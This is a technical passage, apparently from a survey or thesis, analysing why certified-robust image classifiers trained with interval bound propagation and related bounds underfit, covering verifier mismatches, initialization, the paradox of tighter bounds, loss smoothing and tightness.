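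The claim that certified networks underfit CIFAR-10 therefore rests less on published training errors than its familiarity suggests.

### What the test results imply

The test results put some limits on training error. A network cannot be certified on an unperturbed image it misclassifies, so certified error is at least as high as clean error on the same images. At 8/255, the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues misclassified 50.51% of unperturbed test images. In the same comparison, clean test error was 16.66% with ordinary training and 20.33% with adversarial training, so the clean generalization gap of each of those two networks cannot have been larger than its clean test error.

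If the IBP network had a clean gap of 20 points, about the most that the adversarially trained network could have had, it would misclassify about 30% of its training images even without perturbation, and its certified training error would be at least that high. To fit its training data well, it would need a clean gap close to 50 points, which would be very odd for a method that restricts a network so heavily. Serious underfitting at 8/255 is therefore likely, though this is inferred rather than measured. The evidence is much weaker at 2/255, where clean test error is 29.84% and a 20-point gap would leave a clean training error of only about 10%.

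The sequence of networks in the CIFAR-10 plot, which Wong and colleagues call a cascade, is further evidence of underfitting. They train one network, remove every training image it can certify, train a second network on the remaining images, and so on. At test time, the cascade uses the first network that can certify its own prediction. They introduced cascades to reduce bias, which is error that comes from a model fitting the data too little. A cascade makes sense only if the first network leaves many training images uncertified, because the later networks train only on those.

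The cascade lowered reported certified test error from 46.11% to 36.41% at 2/255, and from 78.22% to 70.95% at 8/255, in both cases with residual networks. So the later networks learned something from the leftover images that carried over to new ones. Clean error at 2/255 rose from 31.72% to 35.93%, however. (The certified figures also overstate the protection that the cascade gives. An attacker could move an image to a spot where the first network can no longer prove its answer, and a later network might then prove a different one.)

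Longer training did not do obvious harm either. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs, sixteen times as many as the adversarial runs in which robust overfitting appeared. At 8/255, certified error was 67.96% after 3,200 epochs and 71.70% in a separate run of 350 epochs. The longer run also used a larger batch size (1,600 images rather than 50), and its final error cannot rule out that an earlier epoch was better. Still, 3,200 epochs would have been ample time for a network to memorize its training images the way adversarially trained networks do.

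The evidence on network size is more mixed. With the convex bound at 8/255, a network with about 2.5 million weights had 83.43% certified test error, against 79.25% for one with about 215,000. The larger network also misclassified 80.56% of unperturbed test images, compared with the 90% expected from random guessing. It seems to have learned very little, which suggests that training failed more than that the network was too large.

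Wong and colleagues did report overfitting on MNIST, the easier dataset. As they doubled a network's width four times, its certified test error at radius 0.1 fell from 6.51% to 5.46%, 4.94% and 4.79%, then rose to 5.27%. They attributed the rise to overfitting, but they did not list training errors for these networks, and a wider network can also be harder to bound.

Their MNIST curves are more direct evidence of a generalization gap. To save time, they used random projections to estimate the terms of the bound that were slow to compute, which added noise to the training loss. They observed that this noise narrowed the gap between training and test error, so a gap must have existed without it. The gap was small in absolute terms, because the exact version of the method had only 4.48% certified test error. The underfitting claim therefore applies to harder data and larger radii, not to every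 network trained on a bound.

### Matching the verifier, the radius and the images

IBP training computes bounds for its loss, and the same bounds give a certified training error without extra computation. Certified test error usually comes from a complete verifier instead, so the difference between the two errors is not a generalization gap.

As a hypothetical example, if the IBP error of Gowal and colleagues' 2/255 network were 50% on training images, comparing it with the complete verifier's 49.98% error on test images would suggest almost no generalization gap. IBP's error on the same test images was 55.88%, so using IBP for both sets would give a gap of almost 6 points.

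At 8/255, where the two verifiers give nearly the same results, the same mistake would shift the gap by only about half a point. The size of the error therefore depends on the training method, and it will be largest for networks whose robustness IBP mostly fails to prove.

Errors recorded during training can differ from test errors in several other ways. Gowal and colleagues set the training radius for CIFAR-10 10% above the test radius, so a training log for the 8/255 network would record errors at 8.8/255. They also shifted and mirrored the training images at random, which tends to make them harder to classify. And an average over an epoch includes batches from before the latest weight updates. These differences raise the recorded training error and make the gap look smaller. Ramp-up has the opposite effect, because the network is trained on perturbations smaller than the final radius.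 It took up half of their CIFAR-10 run, so only the part of the log after ramp-up is useful.

The test figure can also be too favourable. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their test-set results. When they instead chose settings using 20% of the training images as a validation set, the resulting networks had strictly worse combinations of clean and certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both radii. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well certified networks generalize. Some of the drop may have come from training on fewer images, but that would also mean that generalization matters.

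Apart from ramp-up, the usual mismatches between training and test measurements make the generalization gap look smaller than it is, which favours the conclusion that certified networks merely underfit. A fair comparison would freeze the final weights and use the same verifier, radius and time limit on unaltered training and test images.

Computation time is not a very good reason to avoid measuring certified accuracy on the training data. For one recent method at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the selected CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and CIFAR-10 has five times as many training images as test images. However, a limit of 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and produced the same ranking of the best networks. Verifying a random sample of images is also enough. With 1,000 images from each set and certified error near 68%, the standard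 error of the gap between training and test certified error is about 2 points, small enough to distinguish a gap of 5 points from one of 40.

### Misclassified, attacked or unproved

Certified error counts every image without a proof, for whatever reason. Four steps sort these images by cause:

1. Classify the unperturbed image. If the answer is wrong, the image is misclassified.
2. Run a strong attack on the images that remain. If it succeeds, the network is vulnerable there.
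3. Compute the IBP bound. If the margin stays positive, the image is certified.
4. Run the complete verifier on the rest. It either finds a proof, finds a harmful perturbation that the attack missed, or runs out of time and leaves the image unproved.

The network has not learned to classify the training images in the first group. It classifies those in the second group correctly but not robustly, and it may already be robust on those in the third.

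Gowal and colleagues published enough results to split the test error at 8/255 for three kinds of training. They retrained the convex-bound and adversarial networks themselves and used PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts as the attack. The split assumes that every misclassified image also counts as a successful attack.

| Test images at 8/255 | IBP training | Convex-bound training | Adversarial training |
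|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 50.51% | 71.03% | 20.33% |
| Correct, but PGD succeeds | 14.72% | 7.11% | 55.62% |
| PGD fails, but no proof | 2.73% | 1.07% | 24.05% |
| Proved robust | 32.04% | 20.79% | 0% |

About three quarters of the IBP network's certified error consists of images that it gets wrong with no attacker present. A perfect verifier could rescue at most 2.73% of the test images. The adversarially trained network has the opposite profile. It classifies four in five unperturbed images correctly and then loses most of them to PGD. The verifier could prove nothing about the remaining 24.05%, some of which may well be robust. (It is a weak example of adversarial training. The larger network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under a twenty-step attack.)

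At 2/255, the third group, images with neither a proof nor a successful attack, matters more. The IBP network misclassified 29.84% of test images, PGD succeeded on another 15.25%, and 4.89% fell in the third group. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which tightens the bound on the output while still using intervals for the intermediate layers. One of its CIFAR-10 networks, trained at 2.2/255 for the 2/255 test, had 26.19% clean error, 40.28% error under PGD and 50.53% certified error. The third group was therefore 10.25% of the images, so the choice of verifier could change the diagnosis here.

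These are test images, so the network may have misclassified some because it never learned images of that kind and others because it failed to generalize. Separating those cases requires the same table for training images. Suppose, as an invented example, that the IBP network misclassified 42% of its training images at 8/255, that the attack succeeded on another 15%, and that a further 3% withstood the attack but could not be certified. Its certified training error would be 60%, and its certified test error would be about 8 points higher, with nearly all of that gap due to plain misclassification. Almost nine tenths of the test error would already be present in training. By comparison, the overfitted ResNet-18 of the previous section had 16% training error under attack and a 41-point gap.

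### Larger training radii and ℓ1 penalties

Two common practices in certified training look like ways to reduce overfitting. Gowal and colleagues recommend training at a larger radius than the one used for testing, because this "creates robust models that generalize better". Kaulen and colleagues include an ℓ1 penalty on the weights in their search for good settings, because it has helped certified training. If certified networks mainly fail to fit their training data, a harder training task and an additional penalty should make the underfitting worse.

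One reply is that an ℓ1 penalty and a larger training radius also shrink the intervals in IBP. Each affine layer multiplies the interval radius by |W|, so the interval width depends directly on the absolute values of the weights, and the ℓ1 penalty is on their sum. A larger training radius has a similar effect because wide intervals then increase the training loss more.

The two-input network from the first section shows that this mechanism can work without any change in overfitting. Setting both hidden values to x1 halved the sum of the absolute first-layer weights, from 4 to 2, but left the margin unchanged, so the original and rewritten forms generalize identically. At an input radius r, however, their IBP limits are

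original: 0.3 − 4r

rewritten: 0.3 − 2r.

At r = 0.1, IBP can certify only the rewritten form. An ℓ1 penalty favours that form, and so does a larger training radius, because the form's advantage in cross-entropy loss grows from 0.10 at r = 0.1 to 0.16 at r = 0.15. Either practice could therefore raise certified accuracy on both training and test images, even in a network that never overfitted.

An ℓ1 penalty can also make the function itself more robust. For a linear classifier with margin w·x + b, the worst perturbation within ε lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Because this expression is exact, penalizing ‖w‖₁ reduces the classifier's actual sensitivity, which can also raise certified accuracy on the training images. Wong and Kolter note that early work on adversarial examples had already connected ℓ1 penalties to robustness in linear models.

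Results from adversarial training are consistent with the reply for ℓ1 penalties. Overfitting is severe in adversarial training, so a remedy for it should help most there. In the experiments of Rice and colleagues, the ℓ1 penalty reduced the late rise in robust error but left the network worse than early stopping did. If the same penalty helps in certified training, a plausible reason is its effect on the intervals. The comparison is loose because the networks and settings differed.

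The reply is weaker for larger training radii. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and reported which network did best at each test radius.

| Test radius | Best training radius, IBP | Best, adversarial training | Best, convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Adversarial training benefited from a larger radius just as IBP did, but it computes no intervals, so the benefit must have another cause. Presumably, a network that withstands perturbations of 0.2 on its training images can lose some robustness on new images and still withstand perturbations of 0.1. That is an improvement in generalization, as Gowal and colleagues say. The same effect could help IBP networks, especially on MNIST, where they fit the training data well enough for the gap between training and test accuracy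 to matter.

They also chose the best IBP networks by their error under the complete verifier, which can often prove robustness that IBP misses. If narrower intervals only made IBP's own proofs easier, much of the advantage should have disappeared in that comparison, though some could have remained because narrow intervals also help a complete verifier finish in time.

The convex-bound networks did best when the training and test radii were equal. At a radius of 0.3 they already misclassified 13.52% of unperturbed test images, compared with 1.66% for the IBP network trained at 0.4. A harder training task seems to have hurt them more than any gain in generalization or tightness helped, as one would expect of networks that underfit.

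On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues found that larger training radii gave IBP networks higher certified accuracy, and that the radius was among the settings that most affected the tradeoff between certified and clean accuracy. In adversarial training, by contrast, early stopping reduces overfitting and greatly improves robust accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy.

Results across different methods also cast doubt on overfitting as the main problem at small radii. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrains certified networks under common conditions, compares their certified accuracy with their tightness. Tightness is the ratio of the true range of a network's output to the range that the bound gives, and the benchmark treats high tightness as a sign of strong regularization. At small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the less regularized networks consistently had higher certified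 accuracy, and the best ones had a tightness close to zero. If overfitting were the main problem, the less regularized networks should have had lower certified accuracy. The pattern does not hold at large radii, where networks with similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy, and reducing regularization in the wrong way can lower it.

Researchers could settle the question directly by training networks with several ℓ1 penalties or training radii, then measuring certified error on training and test images with the same verifier and evaluation radius. If a stronger penalty lowers both errors by similar amounts, it has either improved the fit or made the network easier to verify, and the three-way split would show which. If it raises training error and lowers test error, the network was overfitting.

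## Why a bound is hard to optimize

A certified network can lack guarantees on its training images either because no weights would provide them under the bound, or because such weights exist but training fails to find them. Training on a bound makes such weights harder to find in several ways, beginning with problems at initialization.

### Intervals at initialization

Take a layer with n inputs whose weights start as random numbers with mean zero. In an ordinary forward pass, the positive and negative terms in each sum largely cancel. IBP computes the new interval radius as |W|r, in which every term is positive, so nothing cancels. If the input intervals have an average width of d, the output intervals have an average width of

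n · E|W| · d,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. The ReLU then halves the width on average. (Two intervals of width Δ with centres c and −c have widths after the ReLU that add up to exactly Δ, and at initialization both centres are equally likely.) From one hidden layer to the next, the intervals therefore grow by a factor of

(n/2) · E|W|.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) derived this factor in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* and computed it for the usual initialization methods. One such method, Kaiming initialization, draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/n), which keeps ordinary signals at a constant size from layer to layer. For n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.14, E|W| is about 0.113 and the factor is 5.6. After five such layers, the intervals are about 5,700 times as wide, although the signals are no larger.

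The factor for this method is √(n/π), so it grows as layers get wider. Xavier initialization, another common method, has a smaller factor of √n/4. Shi and colleagues used a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Even with Xavier initialization, its five hidden layers after the first multiply the width of the bounds by 6.0, 6.0, 8.5, 8.5 and 45, which is a combined factor of about 117,000.

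When the intervals are thousands of units wide and the logits are close to 1, the worst-case logits in the training loss are nearly the same for a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck. The loss then mostly measures interval width, and its gradient carries hardly any information about the images. Training can lower the loss by shrinking the weights or switching neurons off, which may leave a network that ignores its input.

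Gowal and colleagues saw training fail in this way on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. No network whose training started at the full radius exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones, so a network that classifies every image as a one gets this score.

### Raising the radius slowly

Their remedy is a schedule for the loss

κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (loss from the IBP bound at radius ε).

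At ε = 0 every interval has zero width, so the two terms are equal. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training takes 100,000 weight updates:

1. For the first 5,000 updates, ε is 0 and κ is 1, which is ordinary training.
2. Over the next 50,000 updates, ε rises linearly to 8.8/255, and κ falls linearly to its final value. Gowal and colleagues tried final values of 0 and 0.5 and kept the better result. With 0.5, the halfway point of this phase has a radius of 4.4/255 and a weight of 0.75 on the clean loss.
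3. The last 45,000 updates use the full radius. The learning rate drops to a tenth of its value at update 60,000 and again at 90,000, so the network has reached the full radius before the updates become small.

MNIST needed a shorter ramp-up, 10,000 of 60,000 updates, whereas ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels took 100,000 of 200,000.

The schedule works because the input intervals are proportional to ε. At a small enough radius, even a network with large growth factors has output intervals narrower than the differences between its logits, so the loss still depends on the images. Training can then reduce the growth a little before the radius increases further. Shi and colleagues describe a long ramp-up as a compute-intensive way to find a better initialization for training at the full radius. One method from 2020 used 900 of its 2,000 epochs for the ramp-up.

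The κ schedule is less important than the ε schedule for getting training to work at all. Gowal and colleagues call the ε schedule necessary, but say that reducing κ slowly improves clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues use an automated search to choose the length of the ramp-up and the start and end values of κ.

Gowal and colleagues give exploding intervals in larger networks as the main reason for scheduling ε. Using a wider network, the usual cure for underfitting, lets the model represent more functions but also makes each layer widen the intervals more at the start of training.

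### A better start and fewer inactive neurons

Shi and colleagues start with narrow intervals instead of waiting for training to narrow them. They draw each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. For n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.025 instead of 0.14.

But smaller weights also shrink the ordinary signals. At n = 100, each layer reduces the signal to about 18% of its previous size, so the intervals still grow by a factor of 5.6 relative to the signal. Changing the standard deviation does not affect this ratio, because it scales the signal and the intervals equally. This may be why the new initialization did not lower certified error on its own. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker signal harms early training, when the radius is small and the task is close to ordinary classification.

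They also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is below zero, its output is zero throughout the neighbourhood, so the output interval has no width. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to lower the loss computed from the bound, but it reduces the network's capacity and blocks gradients. In networks without batch normalization, about 91% of ReLUs were off throughout the neighbourhood and 7% were on throughout it. With batch normalization, the shares were 76% and 21%.

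Here, batch normalization uses statistics from clean images to shift and scale each ReLU's inputs to a standard mean and variance. This moves the intervals closer to zero, so fewer are entirely negative. Earlier certified networks used it in some layers or none, but Shi and colleagues put it after every convolutional and fully connected layer.

During ramp-up, they also add two penalties to the loss. One applies when the average interval in a layer is more than twice as wide as at the input. The other applies when the contributions of always-on and always-off neurons to a layer's mean or variance differ by more than a factor of two. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its target, so the final phase of training minimizes the plain IBP loss.

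The table gives test errors, averaged over five runs, for the seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 epochs and verified with IBP.

| Training procedure | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, no batch normalization | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalization after convolutions only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalization after every layer | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| The same, with the new initialization | 54.59% | 67.63% |
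| The same, with the penalties but not the initialization | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All three changes | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Together, the initialization and the penalties lowered certified error by 1.4 points and clean error by 2.1. They do not change the architecture or the final loss, so they can only have affected where the last phase of training starts and which weights it reaches.

The same argument applies to batch normalization. After training, it is a fixed scaling and shift that can be merged into the preceding layer, and IBP gives the same bound either way. The plain network can therefore represent every function, and obtain every certificate, that the network with batch normalization can. All three changes together lowered certified error by almost 4 points, which suggests that the plain architecture can reach a lower certified error under IBP than its training achieved.

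The errors in the table are for test images, so better generalization could account for some of the improvement. It seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the network misclassifies more than half of the unperturbed images. Shi and colleagues plot certified error on training images for one network, a ResNeXt (a type of residual network) trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The new initialization lowered this error, mainly in the early epochs. That certified training error also fell on CIFAR-10 is still an inference.

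The changes also shorten training. A 160-epoch run took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, while the 2,000-epoch method took roughly 58 processor-hours and reached 66.62% certified error. Cutting the run to 70 epochs raised certified error from 65.58% to 68.81%, so the extra epochs helped. Kaulen and colleagues note that all leading methods now use the penalties. But even the best single run had 65.03% certified error and 51.06% clean error, so better initialization and smoother training removed only a small part of the underfitting.

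### The paradox of tighter bounds

In most experiments, training with a tighter bound gives a worse result, although a tighter bound should make training easier if wide intervals are the problem. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five bounds, using each one for both training and certification.

The bounds differ mainly in how they treat an undecided ReLU, one whose input may be negative or positive within the radius. IBP uses intervals everywhere. hBox uses intervals only for undecided ReLUs and otherwise keeps exact linear expressions, so terms in shared inputs can cancel. DeepZ, which is equivalent to the convex bound of Wong and Kolter, encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN uses the same upper line but chooses its lower line case by case. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the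 output.

To compare tightness, Jovanović and colleagues took one MNIST network trained in the ordinary way and measured the share of images each bound could certify as the radius grew. The second column of the table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a tighter bound. The other columns give the certified accuracy of small convolutional networks trained with each bound.

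| Bound | Area under the curve | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP is the loosest bound in the table, yet it gives the best result on both datasets. There are exceptions at small radii and for perturbations limited in ℓ2 norm. The pattern also held on SVHN and, with one narrow exception, on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in MNIST's format.

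Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimizer, training with a strictly tighter bound could not give lower certified accuracy. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP does on the network with the highest possible certified accuracy under IBP. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good, and the 3-point deficit of hBox on MNIST does not come from a lack of good weights.

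The proof does not quite show that the problem lies in optimization. It concerns the best certified accuracy on a fixed set of images, while training minimizes cross-entropy on the training images, and the weights with the lowest loss need not certify the most images. A network could also do well on its training images but generalize poorly. Jovanović and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with other initializations, optimizers, learning rates, penalties and subsets of the data, and IBP still did better.

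Another explanation, which Jovanović and colleagues trace to the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, is that tighter bounds over-regularize the network. The theorem limits this explanation, because a strictly tighter bound can certify any network that IBP can. Over-regularization may still explain which network results from training.

CROWN-IBP avoids the choice by using both kinds of bound. It starts ramp-up with the tighter bound and shifts weight to IBP in proportion to the radius, so training ends on IBP alone. With long schedules, this often does better than IBP. In the 160-epoch runs of Shi and colleagues, however, a fast version of CROWN-IBP had 69.67% certified error, against 67.01% for IBP on the same network.

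### Jumps in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues explain the paradox by two properties of a bound besides its tightness. The first is continuity, which means that a small enough change in the network's weights always produces a small change in the output limits.

Their smallest example has one input x between −1 and 1 and one trainable number w. Two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is the second minus the first, which is always zero. The lower limit on the output depends on w as follows:

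- For w ≤ −1, both neurons are off and the limit is 0 under IBP and hBox.
- For w between −1 and 1, the ReLUs are undecided. Both bounds treat them as independent numbers between 0 and 1 + w, so the limit is −(1 + w).
- For w ≥ 1, the ReLUs are always on. hBox replaces each with x + w, the two cancel, and the limit is 0. IBP still treats them as independent and gives −2.

hBox is never looser than IBP here, but its limit jumps from −2 to 0 at w = 1. Gradient-based training cannot detect the jump in advance. At w = 0.9 the limit has a slope of −1, so training that tries to raise it will lower w, although the exact answer is only 0.1 away in the other direction. Lowering w leads eventually to −1, where both neurons are off.

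The jump can also undo progress. Suppose w is 1.05, where hBox is exact, and an update for another image moves it to 0.95. The limit drops from 0 to −1.95, and following the new gradient moves w further from 1.05. IBP has no exact region that an update could move w out of, and its limit changes without a jump.

CROWN has jumps for a different reason. For an undecided ReLU, it uses either zero or the ReLU's input as the lower line, depending on whether the input's interval lies more on the negative or the positive side. When the centre of the interval crosses zero, CROWN switches lines and the limit can jump. CROWN-IBP (R) has jumps for the same reason. Jovanović and colleagues prove that IBP and DeepZ are continuous for every network, and observe many jumps with the other three bounds on a five-layer MNIST network.

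The best evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment that deliberately loosens IBP's bounds. One version widens every interval by a constant ω on both sides before each ReLU. The others widen it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumps as the interval's limits change, and a setting F controls how often it jumps. Every version with jumps is strictly tighter than the constant-ω version, which is continuous. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, averaged over four runs.

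| Version of IBP | ω = 0.01 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 85.4% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Jumps, F = 1 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Jumps, F = 100 | 86.1% | 79.9% | 76.7% |
| Jumps, F = 1,000 | 86.1% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter bound performs better with few jumps but fails completely with many large ones, where the 11.3% score is again that of a network that always answers "one". Since the versions with jumps are about equally tight at the same ω, the decline from F = 1 to F = 1,000 is hard to explain by anything but the jumps.

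### Sensitivity to the weights

DeepZ is tight and continuous, yet training with it produced the worst MNIST network in the comparison. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity. To define it, they shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient, keep everything else fixed, and write the output bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can reach.

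IBP and hBox have a sensitivity of 1, because adding up limits and applying a ReLU turn straight lines into pieces of straight lines. DeepZ multiplies an undecided ReLU's input by the slope

λ = u / (u − ℓ),

where ℓ and u are the lower and upper limits of that input. Both limits depend on δ, so λ is already a ratio of polynomials, and each further layer multiplies and adds such ratios. For M neurons per layer and L layers, counting ReLUs as layers of their own, the sensitivity of DeepZ and CROWN is at most

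2 · 3^B · M^(B+1), with B = ⌊L/2⌋ − 1.

For a network with three affine layers and two ReLU layers of 100 neurons each, the degree is 60,000. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima and flat points where gradient descent gets stuck.

A maximum degree is weak evidence on its own, because most of the terms could be too small to matter. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients matter too, and also measured the bounds during training. DeepZ was highly sensitive from very early in training. In one plotted example, gradient ascent on the DeepZ bound stopped at a poor local maximum, while the looser IBP bound rose quickly to a higher value.

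The two properties match the results in the earlier table, since each of the four tighter bounds has jumps, high sensitivity or both. But with only five bounds, other differences between them could fit the results equally well. Attempts to repair the bounds were also inconclusive because the properties are linked. For example, Jovanović and colleagues removed CROWN's switching by always using an undecided ReLU's input as its lower line. This created new jumps where a neuron turns off. Extending the rule to neurons that are always off removed those jumps but made the bound much looser. Both variants produced worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modified bounds did better than IBP.

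### Gaussian loss smoothing

A different approach is to keep the tight bound and smooth the loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) applies this idea to certified training. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss L at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + v)], where each entry of v is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

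The average changes smoothly even where L jumps. Its gradient is

∇L_σ(θ) = E[v · L(θ + v)] / σ²,

which contains no derivative of L. To estimate it, one draws several random changes v, computes the loss at each set of altered weights, and averages the changes in proportion to the losses.

In the hBox example, the lower bound had a slope of −1 at w = 0.9, pointing away from the exact region. Smoothing with σ = 0.2 changes the slope there to about +2.8, because many of the perturbed values of w lie beyond the jump at 1. At w = 0, the jump is too far away to affect the slope, which stays at −1. A larger σ would let the jump affect the slope from farther away, but it would also blur useful detail in the loss.

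The paper uses two algorithms, PGPE and RGS. PGPE uses only values of the loss, so it also works with bounds that are not differentiable. Such methods require a lot of computation, because each evaluation of the loss yields a single number, while the gradient has one entry for each weight. RGS uses gradients of the bound and requires much less computation.

Gradient-based smoothing usually averages the ordinary gradients at randomly altered weights, which evens out a sensitive loss but can miss jumps. In the hBox example, this average is −0.69 at w = 0.9, which still has the wrong sign. Only the estimate computed from loss values includes the jump.

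The paper reports that, with smoothing, tight bounds surpassed the leading methods in many settings when all the methods trained the same architecture. This is good evidence that poor optimization had been limiting tight bounds, because the networks and bounds were already available and only the training procedure was new.

The comparison on a fixed architecture favours tight bounds, however, because it ignores the extra computation they need. With the same computing budget, IBP can train a larger network for longer. Gowal and colleagues needed 2 minutes per epoch with the convex bound of Wong and colleagues and 3.5 seconds with IBP, and they could not scale the convex method to their largest network. Smoothing adds computation for every random change to the weights.

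## How a bound limits what a network can fit

Better training procedures can't help if no weights would satisfy the bound. A network may be able to represent a robust classifier but not one whose robustness can be proved with the bound. For IBP, a ratio called tightness explains this restriction.

### Tightness

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, with no ReLU between the matrices. If every input can move by ε, the true range of each output has a radius of ε times the corresponding row sum of |W₂W₁|. IBP takes absolute values one layer at a time, so it uses the row sums of |W₂||W₁| instead. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define tightness as the ratio of the two:

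τ = (row sum of |W₂W₁|) / (row sum of |W₂||W₁|).

A value of 1 means that the IBP bound is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is very loose.

In the two-input example from the first section, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1). The entries of W₂W₁ = (2, 0) sum to 2, while those of |W₂||W₁| = (2, 2) sum to 4, so the tightness is 0.5. The input x2 reaches the output along two paths, whose weights of 1 and −1 cancel. The rewritten network has neither path and has a tightness of 1.

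Removing those paths did not change the network's output, but cancellation in a trained network is usually partial. Paths with weights of 3 and −2 give an input a net effect of 1, while IBP adds their absolute values to get 5. Replacing them with a single path of weight 1 would fix this for one output, but other outputs use the same hidden neurons and may depend on the old weights.

### What exact bounds require

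Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network on every input box if and only if no input has paths of opposite sign to the same output. This condition strictly limits the signs of the entries in the network's overall weight matrix, W₂W₁. Consider two inputs and two outputs whose weights to and from the hidden neurons are all nonzero. Each hidden neuron provides four paths between them, and the product of the four path weights is positive because each of the neuron's four weights appears in it twice. If the bound is exact, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as its paths, so the product of the four entries for these inputs and outputs is also positive.

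Any three of those signs therefore determine the fourth. In a d × d matrix, this leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs free, or 19 of 100 when d is 10. For example, such a network cannot output both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 with exact bounds, because only one of the four entries is negative. Mao and colleagues conclude that exact bounds impose extreme regularization.

However, the sign rule assumes that the weights are nonzero. If W₁ is the identity matrix, each hidden neuron receives one input, so only one path connects each input to each output and no paths can cancel. Every linear function therefore has a two-layer form with exact bounds, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. At that width, requiring exact bounds limits the weights a linear network can use, but not the linear functions it can represent.

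Narrow layers cannot do this. Mao and colleagues consider d-dimensional data that vary in only k directions. A linear layer with k units can encode such data, and a second layer can reconstruct them perfectly. But if the directions are random and d is large, IBP widens the intervals by a factor of about 2k/π on average, while the true ranges widen by about √(2k/π). For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. A narrow layer can therefore preserve all the information in the data and still make certification much harder.

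### Tightness before and after training

At random initialization, the paths have random signs and largely cancel. In a two-layer network with n hidden neurons, the expected true range grows in proportion to √n and the IBP range in proportion to n, so tightness is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. In a linear network with L layers and no internal layer narrower than n, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋, so a six-layer network of width 500 starts with tightness below 0.0002. The initialization of Shi and colleagues only rescales the weights, so it leaves tightness unchanged.

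Mao and colleagues also prove that IBP training pushes linear networks towards higher tightness, under the strong condition that changes in the weights affect the true ranges proportionally much less than the IBP ranges. Their measurements on ReLU networks are better evidence. They compute tightness at a radius so small that no ReLU switches on or off, which makes the network linear around the image. On a small MNIST network, this local tightness was within 0.5% of the exact tightness at radii up to 0.05, and within about 2% at 0.1.

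The table gives results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that does not use intervals, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR computes them for a small box inside the full neighbourhood. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
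| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

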